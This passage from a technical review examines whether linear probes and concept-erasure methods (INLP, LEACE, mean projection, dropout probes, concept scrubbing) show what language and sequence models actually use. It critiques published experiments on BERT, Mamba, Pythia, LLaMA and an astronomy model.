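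Probes did clearly worse when the researchers replaced the *k* random neurons with *k* random mixtures of all the neurons. Low rank can't fully explain this, because in both of the examples above, random mixtures would do about as well as neurons. Something about the individual neurons must also matter in these networks.

Text embeddings, the vectors that some language models produce to represent whole passages, fit the low-dimensional account better. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first eight of the 3,584 coordinates produced by the model gte-Qwen2, and classification scores barely fell. Keeping randomly chosen coordinates instead gave similar results. Truncation lowered scores more on retrieval, which requires finding the right document among many similar ones.

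They also used each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions in which nearby points vary. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 22 with classification prompts and 32 to 36 with retrieval prompts. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) found the same contrast in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, where gte-Qwen2's classification scores stayed nearly flat down to 256 coordinates but its retrieval scores were already worse at 1,024. Milder cuts did little harm to either kind of task in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on 26 tasks after removing a random half of the coordinates.

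### Redundant neurons and layers in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues had reported redundant neurons in language models several years earlier, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They pooled the 9,984 neurons in BERT's 13 layers, grouped those with correlated activations, and kept one neuron at random from each group. This let them discard 85 percent of BERT's neurons, and 92 percent of those in a similar model called XLNet, without lowering the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the rest.

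Most of the discarded neurons were probably not duplicates. At the threshold used for those figures, neurons with a correlation of about 0.3 could share a group, and at that correlation one neuron accounts for only 9 percent of the other's variance. The result looks more like information spread over many weakly related neurons, as in the example with 1,000 noisy neurons.

In another test, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by their usefulness for a task and looked for the smallest set that kept 97 percent of the accuracy. BERT needed 290 neurons to label parts of speech but only 10 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. The researchers counted all the other neurons as redundant, including any that were irrelevant to the task. Showing that the discarded neurons also encoded the answer would require training a classifier on them. For sentence-level tasks, such as the question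 comparison, the researchers had fine-tuned the networks first, which may have concentrated the answer in a few neurons.

Whole layers could be redundant too. For some word-level tasks, up to 11 BERT layers could each be probed alone with results within 1 percent of a probe on all the layers together. For one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, no single layer came that close. The residual stream carries information forward, so a concept that can be read from 11 layers was not necessarily computed separately in each one.

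### Measuring the overlap between halves of a layer

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, measured redundancy with mutual information. The mutual information I(Z; D) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about D. In their test, Z was a 768-number activation from BERT's fourth layer and D was a word's depth in its sentence's parse tree, a diagram of grammatical structure. They split Z into a first half Z₁ and a second half Z₂, and counted the encoding as redundant if

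I(Z₁; D) + I(Z₂; D) > I(Z; D).

If each half contains a copy of the same yes-or-no fact, the left side is two bits and the right side is one. If the halves contain separate pieces of information about D, the two sides can be equal. The left side can also be smaller. For example, if D depends on whether two random bits match, neither bit alone gives any information about D.

In the original BERT, the two halves of the layer had 2.2 and 2.6 nats of information about depth, and the whole layer had 2.7 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second half alone therefore had nearly all of the layer's information about depth. The researchers trained a network to estimate a lower bound for each value, so an underestimate for the whole layer would exaggerate the overlap between the halves. But the overlap was 2.1 nats (2.2 + 2.6 − 2.7), and the estimates varied by less than 0.2 nats between runs.

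This measure depends on the choice of coordinates. For the earlier example h = (c, c), with both values of c equally likely, the overlap is one bit. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activations become (1.41c, 0) and the overlap is zero, although a linear probe on both coordinates works as well as before. Overlap between halves is therefore evidence of redundancy among neurons, but it doesn't measure how many directions the concept occupies.

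### Reading a concept after deleting a probe's direction

Researchers can study directions rather than neurons by deleting a probe's direction and refitting the probe, as in one round of INLP. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this in *Death by a Thousand Directions* for 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams and weapons, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a probe for each kind at every layer. Average accuracy was about 0.90 for the original probes and 0.87 for the refitted ones.

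Shah and colleagues take this to suggest that the representation of each kind of harm is more complex than one direction. But as with INLP, a refitted probe can also succeed because the first probe's direction differed from the mean difference. The datasets were also small, with ten harmful prompts of each kind and ten safe ones for comparison. Sets this small differ in many incidental ways, any of which could support a second probe. When the researchers combined the original probes into one detector and tried it on other datasets, its average accuracy was only 0.65.

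The 55 original directions were also nearly identical. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of their total squared length. For the refitted probes, one direction accounted for at least 84 percent. The directions may be similar partly because all the probes used the same kind of safe prompt for comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of 55 separate redundant codes.

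In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) chose directions in a way that avoids the mismatch between probes and mean differences. They gave two-digit addition and multiplication problems to three language models and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. For each of 108 concepts, such as a digit or a carry, they averaged the activations for each value and kept the directions along which the averages differed more than chance would explain. They found at least one such direction in 89 percent of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. The resulting subspaces had a median rank of 9, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199, out of 4,096 dimensions.

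We have to compare the rank of such a subspace with the number of values the concept can take before calling it redundant. A decimal digit has ten values, so we would expect a rank of nine.

The residual stream also had structure outside these subspaces. If the remaining activations were pure noise with variance σ² in every direction, the largest variance along any direction would be about

σ²(1 + √γ)²,

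where γ is the number of remaining dimensions divided by the number of problems. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, with 9,963 problems, this limit is about 2.7σ². In the addition tests, the largest remaining variance averaged six to eight times the limit and reached 27 times in one case.

That structure is unlikely to be more linear copies of the same concept. Removing the subspace makes the class averages nearly equal, so by the equal-means theorem there is little left for another linear probe to find. The structure could instead represent other concepts, or the same concept in a form that changes with context.

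A probe for one concept can also succeed by reading a related one. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the two numbers' last digits. The subspaces of about 80 percent of concept pairs in addition and 90 percent in multiplication aligned more closely than random ones. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues also examined geometric patterns, such as digits arranged along a helix. When they removed the directions of related concepts, the evidence for a concept's own pattern weakened in 81 percent of 1,330 cases.

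### Dropout probes

Redundancy can mislead researchers who use probes to edit activations. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image network with two identical neurons that both encode whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. A probe might learn to read one neuron while later layers use the other. An edit guided by the probe would then have no effect, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the concept.

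Their remedy is to apply dropout to the probe's inputs during training. Take h = (c, c), a probe with weights w₁ and w₂, and dropout that hides each input half the time. The average squared error in predicting c is

(1 − (w₁ + w₂)/2)² + (w₁² + w₂²)/4.

The first term depends only on the sum of the weights, and for a given sum, the second term is smallest when the weights are equal. The best probe gives both copies a weight of 2/3 and has an error of 1/3, while the best probe that reads only one copy has an error of 1/2. Without dropout, both kinds of probe could reach zero error.

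Dropout also turns a linear probe towards the mean difference. As the dropout rate approaches 1, the weight on each neuron becomes proportional to that neuron's covariance with the label divided by the neuron's variance. In the earlier example, where the best probe was (4, 1) and the mean difference was (1, 1), heavy dropout would change the probe's direction to about (1.6, 1).

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues used probes to give an image classifier information about whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. This raised its accuracy from about 51 percent to 53 percent without dropout and 54 percent with dropout. But in a driving simulation, where they used probes to give a car information about traffic outside its view, varying the dropout rate from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference.

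The results for language were stronger. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues gave BERT ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the missing verb should be plural if the girl and the dog are both tall. They edited the activations until a probe's output matched one parse or the other, then checked whether BERT's verb predictions changed to match. Edits based on parse-depth probes had little or no effect when the probes were trained without dropout, and a much larger effect when they were trained with a dropout rate of 0.4. Edits based on dropout probes also had clear effects in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, where earlier work had found no use of syntax.

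The dropout probes were worse at predicting parses, so better accuracy doesn't explain these effects. Larger edits might disturb the network more, but that wouldn't explain why the answers moved toward the chosen parse. Still, a dropout probe spreads its edits over every copy it finds, so a successful edit doesn't identify which copies the network uses.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues also tested two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Editing the parse never changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percent, at any dropout rate. In their mutual-information test, a model trained on this task encoded as much information about parse depth as the question-answering model (2.8 nats), and nearly all of it was available from one half of the layer. The experiment found no sign that the entailment models used this redundantly encoded syntax, but it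 could have missed a weak influence because both models answered "entailment" to every test prompt.

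## Deleting a probed subspace and running the model

The most direct way to test whether a network uses what a probe has found is to delete the probe's directions while the network runs and measure how much worse it performs. The result depends heavily on which directions the researcher deletes and how many, so two experiments on the same network can disagree about whether a concept is vital or unused.

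### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, the best-known version of this experiment. They used INLP to delete a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then had BERT predict the words of a text. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

The experiment had two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. The second gives the edited model the correct label for each word. If the deletion removed only the intended property, supplying the labels should restore the accuracy.

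*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the original six properties. In the version below, BERT could see each word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94.1 percent. A word's grammatical role is a label such as subject or object.

| Property | INLP directions | After INLP | After as many random deletions | Mean projection or LEACE directions | After mean projection | After LEACE | After as many random deletions |
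|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 41 | 79.5% | 86.8% | about 94% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 45 | 65.4% | 71.0% | about 94% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 12 | 86.9% | 90.2% | about 94% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, random deletions hurt BERT more than INLP did for two of the three properties. Elazar and colleagues had not found this for any of the three. When they deleted fine part of speech, for example, accuracy fell to 12.3 percent, compared with 56.5 percent after random deletions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to chance factors in INLP, which needed more rounds in their replication.

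The random control also removed more dimensions than INLP did. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions delete all of them. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove fewer dimensions than there are directions. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, INLP's 738 directions for grammatical role lowered the rank of the activations by only 425, whereas 738 random directions would lower it by 738, leaving 30 dimensions. The comparison therefore can't show whether BERT uses grammatical role.

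Mean projection and LEACE give clearer evidence than INLP. After either deletion, a new probe's accuracy was at most four percentage points above that of always guessing the most common label, and both methods harmed BERT's performance more than deleting the same number of random directions. When the words were hidden and BERT had to rely on context, deleting fine part of speech cut its accuracy from 57.0 percent to 34.2 percent with mean projection and 37.6 percent with LEACE. Restoring the labels also worked better after these two methods than after INLP. The code BERT uses therefore includes at least some of the few dozen deleted directions.

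The size of the drop is less informative. Mean projection and LEACE target the same linear information, but accuracy was three to seven points lower after mean projection, probably because of how the edit disturbs the rest of the activation. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues saw a larger gap when they erased part-of-speech information before every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Random deletions left it at 0.69. A researcher who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

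The erasure method can also change which layers appear to use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

### One direction or several

Many researchers delete only the direction that a single probe finds, which can be misleading. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, the experimenter trained a classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from halfway through the model's 48 layers. After the experimenter deleted the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90 percent accuracy, down from 95, and GPT-2's text hardly changed.

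Deleting a single direction chosen with RLACE, the adversarial method, brought a new classifier's accuracy down to about 50 percent, even though the previous result looks like a concept spread over many directions. GPT-2 also began to write "she" where "he" was appropriate. The RLACE direction and the original classifier's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. The original classifier's direction separated the two kinds of sentence most cleanly, but the sentences differed by a larger amount along the RLACE direction.

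The experiment is only suggestive because it had just three completions per prompt and no random control. Deleting the RLACE direction also changed all three completions of a prompt about unicorns. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, deleting the RLACE direction impaired writing on every subject. Still, the contrast within GPT-2 shows that when deleting a probe's direction has a weak effect, getting a stronger one doesn't necessarily require deleting more directions.

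Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, varied the number of directions. They gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them. Then they reversed the activation's values along those directions where necessary, so that every INLP classifier placed the missing verb inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should now favour "are", which agrees with "officers".

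Editing the middle layers raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, while edits to ten random eight-dimensional subspaces produced no such pattern. Probes were more than 90 percent accurate at every layer after the initial word embeddings, so the edit did not work at most of the layers where the concept was readable.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with subspaces of other ranks, including 32 and 64, and found much the same trends. This is some evidence against a code that needs dozens of directions. At the two highest ranks, however, edits to the word embeddings also changed predictions in sentences without relative clauses, so the extra directions captured something other than relative clauses.

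The researchers also multiplied the edited values by four, so the similar results at different ranks don't show that eight directions hold the whole code. A strong enough edit to part of a redundant code can outweigh the rest. For example, suppose the layer after the earlier h = (c, c) acts on the sum of the two copies. Reversing one copy and multiplying it by four changes the sum from 2c to −4c + c = −3c, which flips the output even though the other copy is intact.

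### Refitting the probe after one deletion

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested systematically whether deleting a probe's direction removes the concept. He trained small networks on three tasks in which the correct answer changes as the network reads:

- In Parity, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network reports after each digit whether it has seen an odd number of 1s.
- In S₃, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network tracks which of the six possible arrangements results.
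- In Dyck-2, the input is a sequence of brackets of two types, and the network reports how deeply they are nested, from 0 to 10.

He used a transformer, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and two newer designs that also carry a running state from token to token (Mamba and Mamba-2). Each network had four layers of width 128. He used four random starting points, or seeds, for each combination of task and design, which made 60 networks.

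For each network, Jiang trained a probe to read the correct answer from a layer, deleted the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Probe accuracy also recovered when he deleted every direction the first probe used (ten for Dyck-2).

Deleting one direction lowered the networks' performance by between 0 and 4.9 percent on Parity and S₃. On Dyck-2, it lowered the transformer's performance by close to a third. Jiang argues that neither result can show whether a network depends on the concept, because the layer still encoded the concept after the deletion.

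The small drops can't show that the networks ignored the concept, because a probe can find one copy while the network uses another, as Tucker and colleagues had warned. But the large drop on Dyck-2 does show that the transformer was using the deleted direction, even if it could have read the concept elsewhere. Deleting random directions along which the activations varied by a similar amount caused drops of at most 0.4 percent.

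The small drops are also less certain than the refit results. An appendix to the paper gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, and Jiang does not reconcile these with the figures in the main text.

### Deleting directions until probes fail

Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until a new probe fell to chance or the number of directions reached 100. He measured the damage as a share of the network's accuracy above chance:

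loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

For example, if a network's accuracy on Parity falls from 100 to 55 percent, it loses 45 of its 50 points above chance, so its loss is 90 percent. Chance is 50 percent for Parity and about 9 percent for Dyck-2. The table gives averages over four seeds, with the loss from deleting a random subspace of the same rank in brackets.

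| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss at 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% (0.1%) | 51.6% (0.0%) |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% (0.0%) | 36.8% (0.0%) |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% (0.0%) | 97.5% (0.0%) |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% (0.0%) | 44.6% (0.0%) |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% (2.4%) | 59.7% (0.0%) |
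| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% (58.6%) | 82.9% (3.8%) |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 100 | 44.6% | 69.9% (30.7%) | 56.4% (3.2%) |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba-2 | 100 | 40.2% | 85.0% (35.4%) | 67.2% (1.0%) |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 100 | 42.2% | 85.7% (63.1%) | 57.1% (28.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | GRU | 100 | 38.1% | 90.4% (64.1%) | 72.6% (14.0%) |

The results for S₃ resembled those for Parity, with losses of 85 to 98 percent, compared with at most 4 percent for random subspaces. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the representations that had looked inert when only a single direction was deleted.

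The LSTM on Parity doesn't quite fit this conclusion. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still decode parity with 85.9 percent accuracy, but the network had lost nearly all of its ability to report it. By Jiang's standard, these deletions had not removed the concept, so the loss shows that the network could no longer use what remained.

On Dyck-2, the deletions did not bring probes down to chance in any of the five designs. They also removed more than three quarters of the layer, and random deletions of that size did a lot of damage. Deleting only 32 directions gave more useful results. The transformer and the two Mamba designs lost 56 to 83 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for random subspaces. The evidence for the LSTM and GRU is weaker because they lost 28 and 14 percent under random deletions.

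Jiang also compared the four attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, in the first layer of the Dyck-2 transformer. All four attended almost equally to unmatched open brackets. He infers that no single head is necessary, although the network depends on the directions they all write to. A network's components can therefore be redundant even when the directions they write to are not.

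### How many directions the output layer uses

INLP deleted 66 to 100 directions on Parity, but the networks may have been using only one. In most of the Parity and S₃ experiments, Jiang edited the last layer, which is normally followed only by a rescaling step and a linear output layer. The output layer computes a score for "odd" and a score for "even", and the network gives the answer with the higher score. Its choice therefore depends on a single direction, the difference between the two sets of output weights, adjusted for the rescaling. Deleting that direction would make the network give the same answer to every input.

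If Jiang's networks have this structure, the last layer contains far more readable information about parity than the output layer uses. That would also explain why deleting the probe's direction had so little effect. The probe and the output layer would have learned different directions for separating odd from even, so the output layer's direction still carried the signal after the probe's was deleted. INLP needed many rounds to remove enough of that signal.

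This argument does not extend to Dyck-2, where Jiang edited earlier layers. The layers after the edit can combine many directions, so the number of directions in the output layer doesn't limit how many the network uses.

### The network that lost nothing

In one of the four Mamba networks trained on Parity, INLP deleted 23 directions from the last layer. A new probe was then right only 51.4 percent of the time, close to chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. In Jiang's experiments with the small networks, this was the only case in which linear erasure succeeded without making the network worse at its task.

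If the network had stored another linear copy of parity, the new probe should have found it. Later layers are also unlikely to have recomputed parity, because the edit was at the last layer.

The rescaling step may be responsible. Suppose after the deletion, one coordinate is always 1, and another is ±1 when the count is odd and ±3 when it is even, with each sign equally likely. The two classes have the same average, so an ordinary linear probe finds nothing. But if the network rescales every activation to length 1, the first coordinate becomes 0.71 for odd counts and 0.32 for even ones, and a linear output layer can tell them apart. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a linear signal that the output layer could still use. Training a nonlinear probe on the edited activations and a linear probe on the rescaled ones would help distinguish these explanations.

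This finding comes from one network, so we can't infer from it how common such codes are. Jiang also warns against treating the finding as peculiar to Mamba, because results varied widely between seeds in several of the experiments.

### Larger models

Jiang repeated the erasure on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, which he fine-tuned on Parity and Dyck-2. Their layers are 768 wide, so he raised the limit to 256 directions. Even so, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

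On Parity, deleting the probed subspace removed 71 percent of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 89 percent of Mamba's, while deleting random subspaces removed 2.4 and 1.3 percent. After the probed subspace was deleted, a new probe could still read parity from Mamba's activations with 63.5 percent accuracy. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 92 percent from deleting the probed subspace, but it also lost 42 percent from deleting a random one. Mamba lost 71 percent from deleting the probed subspace and 10 percent from deleting a random one.

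Jiang attributes the incomplete erasure to wider layers holding the concept more redundantly. He may be right, but a wider layer also gives INLP's probes more ways to miss the mean difference, which adds rounds even without redundancy. He also treats the losses as a lower bound on the losses that complete erasure would cause. But the deleted directions may have carried other information the model needed, so the losses are not a lower bound on how much the model depends on the concept.

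A sweep across the layers, deleting a single direction at each, showed that deletion can have little effect at the layer where a probe is most accurate. On Dyck-2, probes on Mamba-130M were most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0 percent, but deleting the probe's direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 percent. Deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46 percent. The pattern was weaker in Pythia-160M, where deletion reduced performance by 19 percent at the last layer and had its largest effect, 30 percent, four layers earlier.

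Jiang also replaced Mamba's whole activation at one token, in the second-to-last layer, with the activation from a different input. On Parity, this shifted the output 97.5 percent of the way towards the answer for the other input. The activation at that token was therefore nearly enough to determine the answer, even though deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect at any layer.

### What random deletions can rule out

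Haghighatkhah and colleagues objected that INLP's later rounds act much like random deletions. If that explained Jiang's results, deleting random subspaces of the same rank would do similar damage. On Parity and S₃ it did almost none, so general damage can't explain the losses there. On Dyck-2, the objection is plausible when 100 directions are deleted, but much less so with 32.

However, deleting a random subspace is a weak control for a concept with two values. Suppose a network's answer depends on whether the activation's value along one direction is positive. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 shrinks that direction's own contribution to about 22 percent of its original size, on average, but the value usually keeps its sign, so the network can give the same answer as before. A network that has to distinguish eleven depths is easier to disrupt, which may be why random deletions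 did so much more harm on Dyck-2.

INLP's directions also tend to pick up features that correlate with the concept, so deleting them damages those features too, and deleting a random subspace doesn't reproduce that effect. Jiang matched the variance of his random directions to the probe's when he deleted a single direction, but not when he deleted dozens. A stricter control would match both rank and variance, or delete the directions that INLP finds for a different concept.

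Random controls also do not test the other half of the objection, that INLP deletes many directions because it chooses them badly. Jiang erased concepts only with INLP, not with the mean difference or LEACE. By the equal-means theorem, deleting one direction is enough to make parity linearly unreadable, five for S₃ and ten for Dyck-2.

Deleting those few directions would distinguish between two explanations. If new probes fell to chance and the network lost as much accuracy as it did with INLP, a small subspace would be enough to explain the dependence, and the high counts would mostly reflect INLP's choice of directions. If new probes fell to chance but the network kept working, it would have to be using a nonlinear code, using a code that changes with context, or recovering the concept from other tokens. At the last layer, the first outcome is close to certain, because a linear output layer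 can't reliably separate classes with equal averages unless the rescaling step helps it. The test would be most informative on Dyck-2, where several later layers could use the activations in other ways.

### Checks for a deletion experiment

The refit check is the easiest safeguard, since it requires training only one more probe. If the new probe succeeds, the concept is still available, and a small drop in performance is not evidence that the network ignores the concept. If the new probe fails, a nonlinear probe is worth trying as well.

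A random control should match the rank of the deletion, not the number of vectors the method produced, because the two can be very different, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment shows. The control should also have similar variance where possible.

Recent work applies these checks unevenly. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 945 combinations of feature, network and task by erasing 63 standard features of brain recordings, such as the power in a frequency band, from three networks trained on five clinical tasks. The controls were random subspaces, shuffled labels and random noise. The researchers classed 68.6 percent of the combinations as used by the network and another 21.1 percent as readable but not shown to be used. But the random subspace did not always have the same rank as the deleted one. The researchers also refitted a probe after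 each deletion, but a combination could count as used even if that probe still worked. Features of brain recordings are often correlated, so erasing one may also have removed others that the network was using.

The probe and the deletion must act on the same activations, which is easy to get wrong. The software for Mamba returns each layer's output in two parts, and the residual stream is their sum. A researcher who saves only the part labelled "residual" gets the stream from one layer too early. In Jiang's measurements, that stream differed from the correct one by 31 percent of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 percent at either end. Pythia's software applies a final normalisation to the last activation it returns, but an edit to the last layer comes before that normalisation.

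Rescaling the data before training a probe can cause a similar problem. Suppose two units are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 0.1. A probe trained on standardised values gives them equal weight, which corresponds to the direction (0.1, 10) in the original units. The mean difference points along (10, 0.1), almost at right angles to it, so deleting the probe's direction barely changes the first unit. Jiang therefore compared the variance along each probe's direction with the variance along random directions. For Mamba-130M on Parity the two were about equal, so he does not count the tiny effect of deleting the probe's direction as evidence about what the model uses.

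The choice of layer can matter just as much. On Dyck-2, probes on the small Mamba networks reached 100 percent accuracy at more than one layer, and the layer picked as best was the third for some seeds and the fourth for others. Deletion lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percent at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth, so an average over seeds would have mixed two different measurements. Jiang avoided this by choosing the earliest layer whose probe accuracy was within half a percentage point of the best.

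Finally, researchers should report results at several ranks, with a random control at each. On Dyck-2, increasing the number of deleted directions from 32 to 100 raised the transformer's loss only from 83 to 93 percent, while the loss from random deletions rose from 4 to 59 percent. Most of the damage specific to the concept had therefore appeared by 32 directions. For a concept with *k* values, a good starting point is the *k* − 1 directions that span the differences between the class averages.

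## Concepts that return in later layers after deletion

A concept can be completely erased from one layer and be readable again in the next. If a researcher erases it once and the network still works, the concept may therefore have been missing from only one layer.

### How an erased concept comes back

Attention can copy the concept back from tokens the researcher left unedited, such as "keys" in the earlier example about plurality. The concept can return even if the researcher edits every token, because researchers often fit the eraser to the average of the tokens' activations, where information can cancel out. Suppose one token holds y and another holds −y. Their average is always zero, so a probe on the average finds nothing. But an attention module that gives the tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25 writes 0.5y, which a probe can read.

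Later layers can also recompute the concept from the features that produced it. Let a and b be independent, each +1 or −1, and let a layer hold (a, b, ab). The product ab has zero covariance with both a and b, so linear erasure of ab deletes the third coordinate and leaves the other two unchanged. The next MLP can then multiply a and b to recover ab.

Or the erased layer may keep a nonlinear trace of the concept, as in the earlier example with one class at ±2 and the other at ±1. An MLP that takes the absolute value turns this trace into a linear signal.

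A nonlinear probe on the edited token can help narrow down why a concept returns after deletion. If the token's activation still contains the information, the probe can recover the concept from a and b or from a nonlinear trace. If even a strong nonlinear probe fails there but a linear probe succeeds on the same token in a later layer, attention probably brought the information from other tokens.

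### Spatial extent in a model of galaxies

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured such a return in AION-1, a transformer trained on telescope data. They used its 12-block encoder to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from brightness measurements and an image. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions account for.

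The model uses a galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light spreads. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556. Predictions from the brightness measurements alone reached 0.869, so using the misleading images gave worse predictions than using no images.

In the first block, several attention heads carried information about spatial extent. A probe on the most informative head had an R² of 0.767, and a probe on the other eleven heads together had an R² of 0.771. Setting the most informative head's output to zero changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.002 for both compact and extended galaxies.

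Zhang and colleagues then erased spatial extent from the first block's whole output with LEACE, which needs only one direction for a concept that is a single number. As a control, they fitted the same kind of eraser to shuffled labels. They trained new probes at every later stage, with these results:

| Stage | Spatial extent, no edit | Spatial extent, erased | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, erased | Redshift, shuffled control |
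|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Output of block 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention module restored almost all of the linear signal. Redshift also recovered at first, but the gap then widened to about five times the control's by the end of the encoder, so the restored signal did not fully replace the original. Some of the lasting loss may come from other information that correlates with spatial extent, which linear erasure also removes.

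The experiment doesn't show how the signal returned. Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average over 585 tokens, so individual tokens could still have held spatial extent in forms that cancelled out in the average. Block 2 might then have restored the signal just by weighting the tokens unevenly. The researchers also note that their probes can't distinguish a recomputed copy of the old representation from a different one. Because they measured redshift with a probe after the erasure, the results don't show how much worse the model's own predictions became.

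### Erasing a concept at every layer

If a concept can return after each deletion, a researcher can erase it again at each layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in *LEACE*, called concept scrubbing:

1. Fit an eraser to the activations at the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

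The order matters because each edit changes what later layers receive. Suppose the mean difference at some layer is (1, 1) in the unedited model, but edits to earlier layers remove the source of the first coordinate, so the difference becomes (0, 1). An eraser fitted to the unedited model would delete the direction (1, 1), leaving a difference of (−½, ½) that a probe could still read.

The earlier figures for LLaMA 7B come from this procedure, which Belrose and colleagues used to remove part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and tested them on another four million. As a control, they deleted random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. They also compared LEACE with an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the loss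 from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random subspaces | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
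| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletions did almost no damage, so the models depend on something in the scrubbed subspaces. But the losses probably overstate how much the models depend on part of speech itself. After LEACE scrubbing, three of the Pythia models predicted text worse than they would have by using token frequencies alone, and after SAL scrubbing, all seven models did. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use token frequencies, so the edits must also have disrupted other processing.

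These results also don't show how much of the damage came from preventing the concept's return. Measuring that would require erasing part of speech at single layers of the same models for comparison, but Belrose and colleagues ran their single-layer tests on BERT.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed narrower concepts from a small transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers. They trained it either to translate English into Japanese or to convert sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam", but in the test sentences they modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

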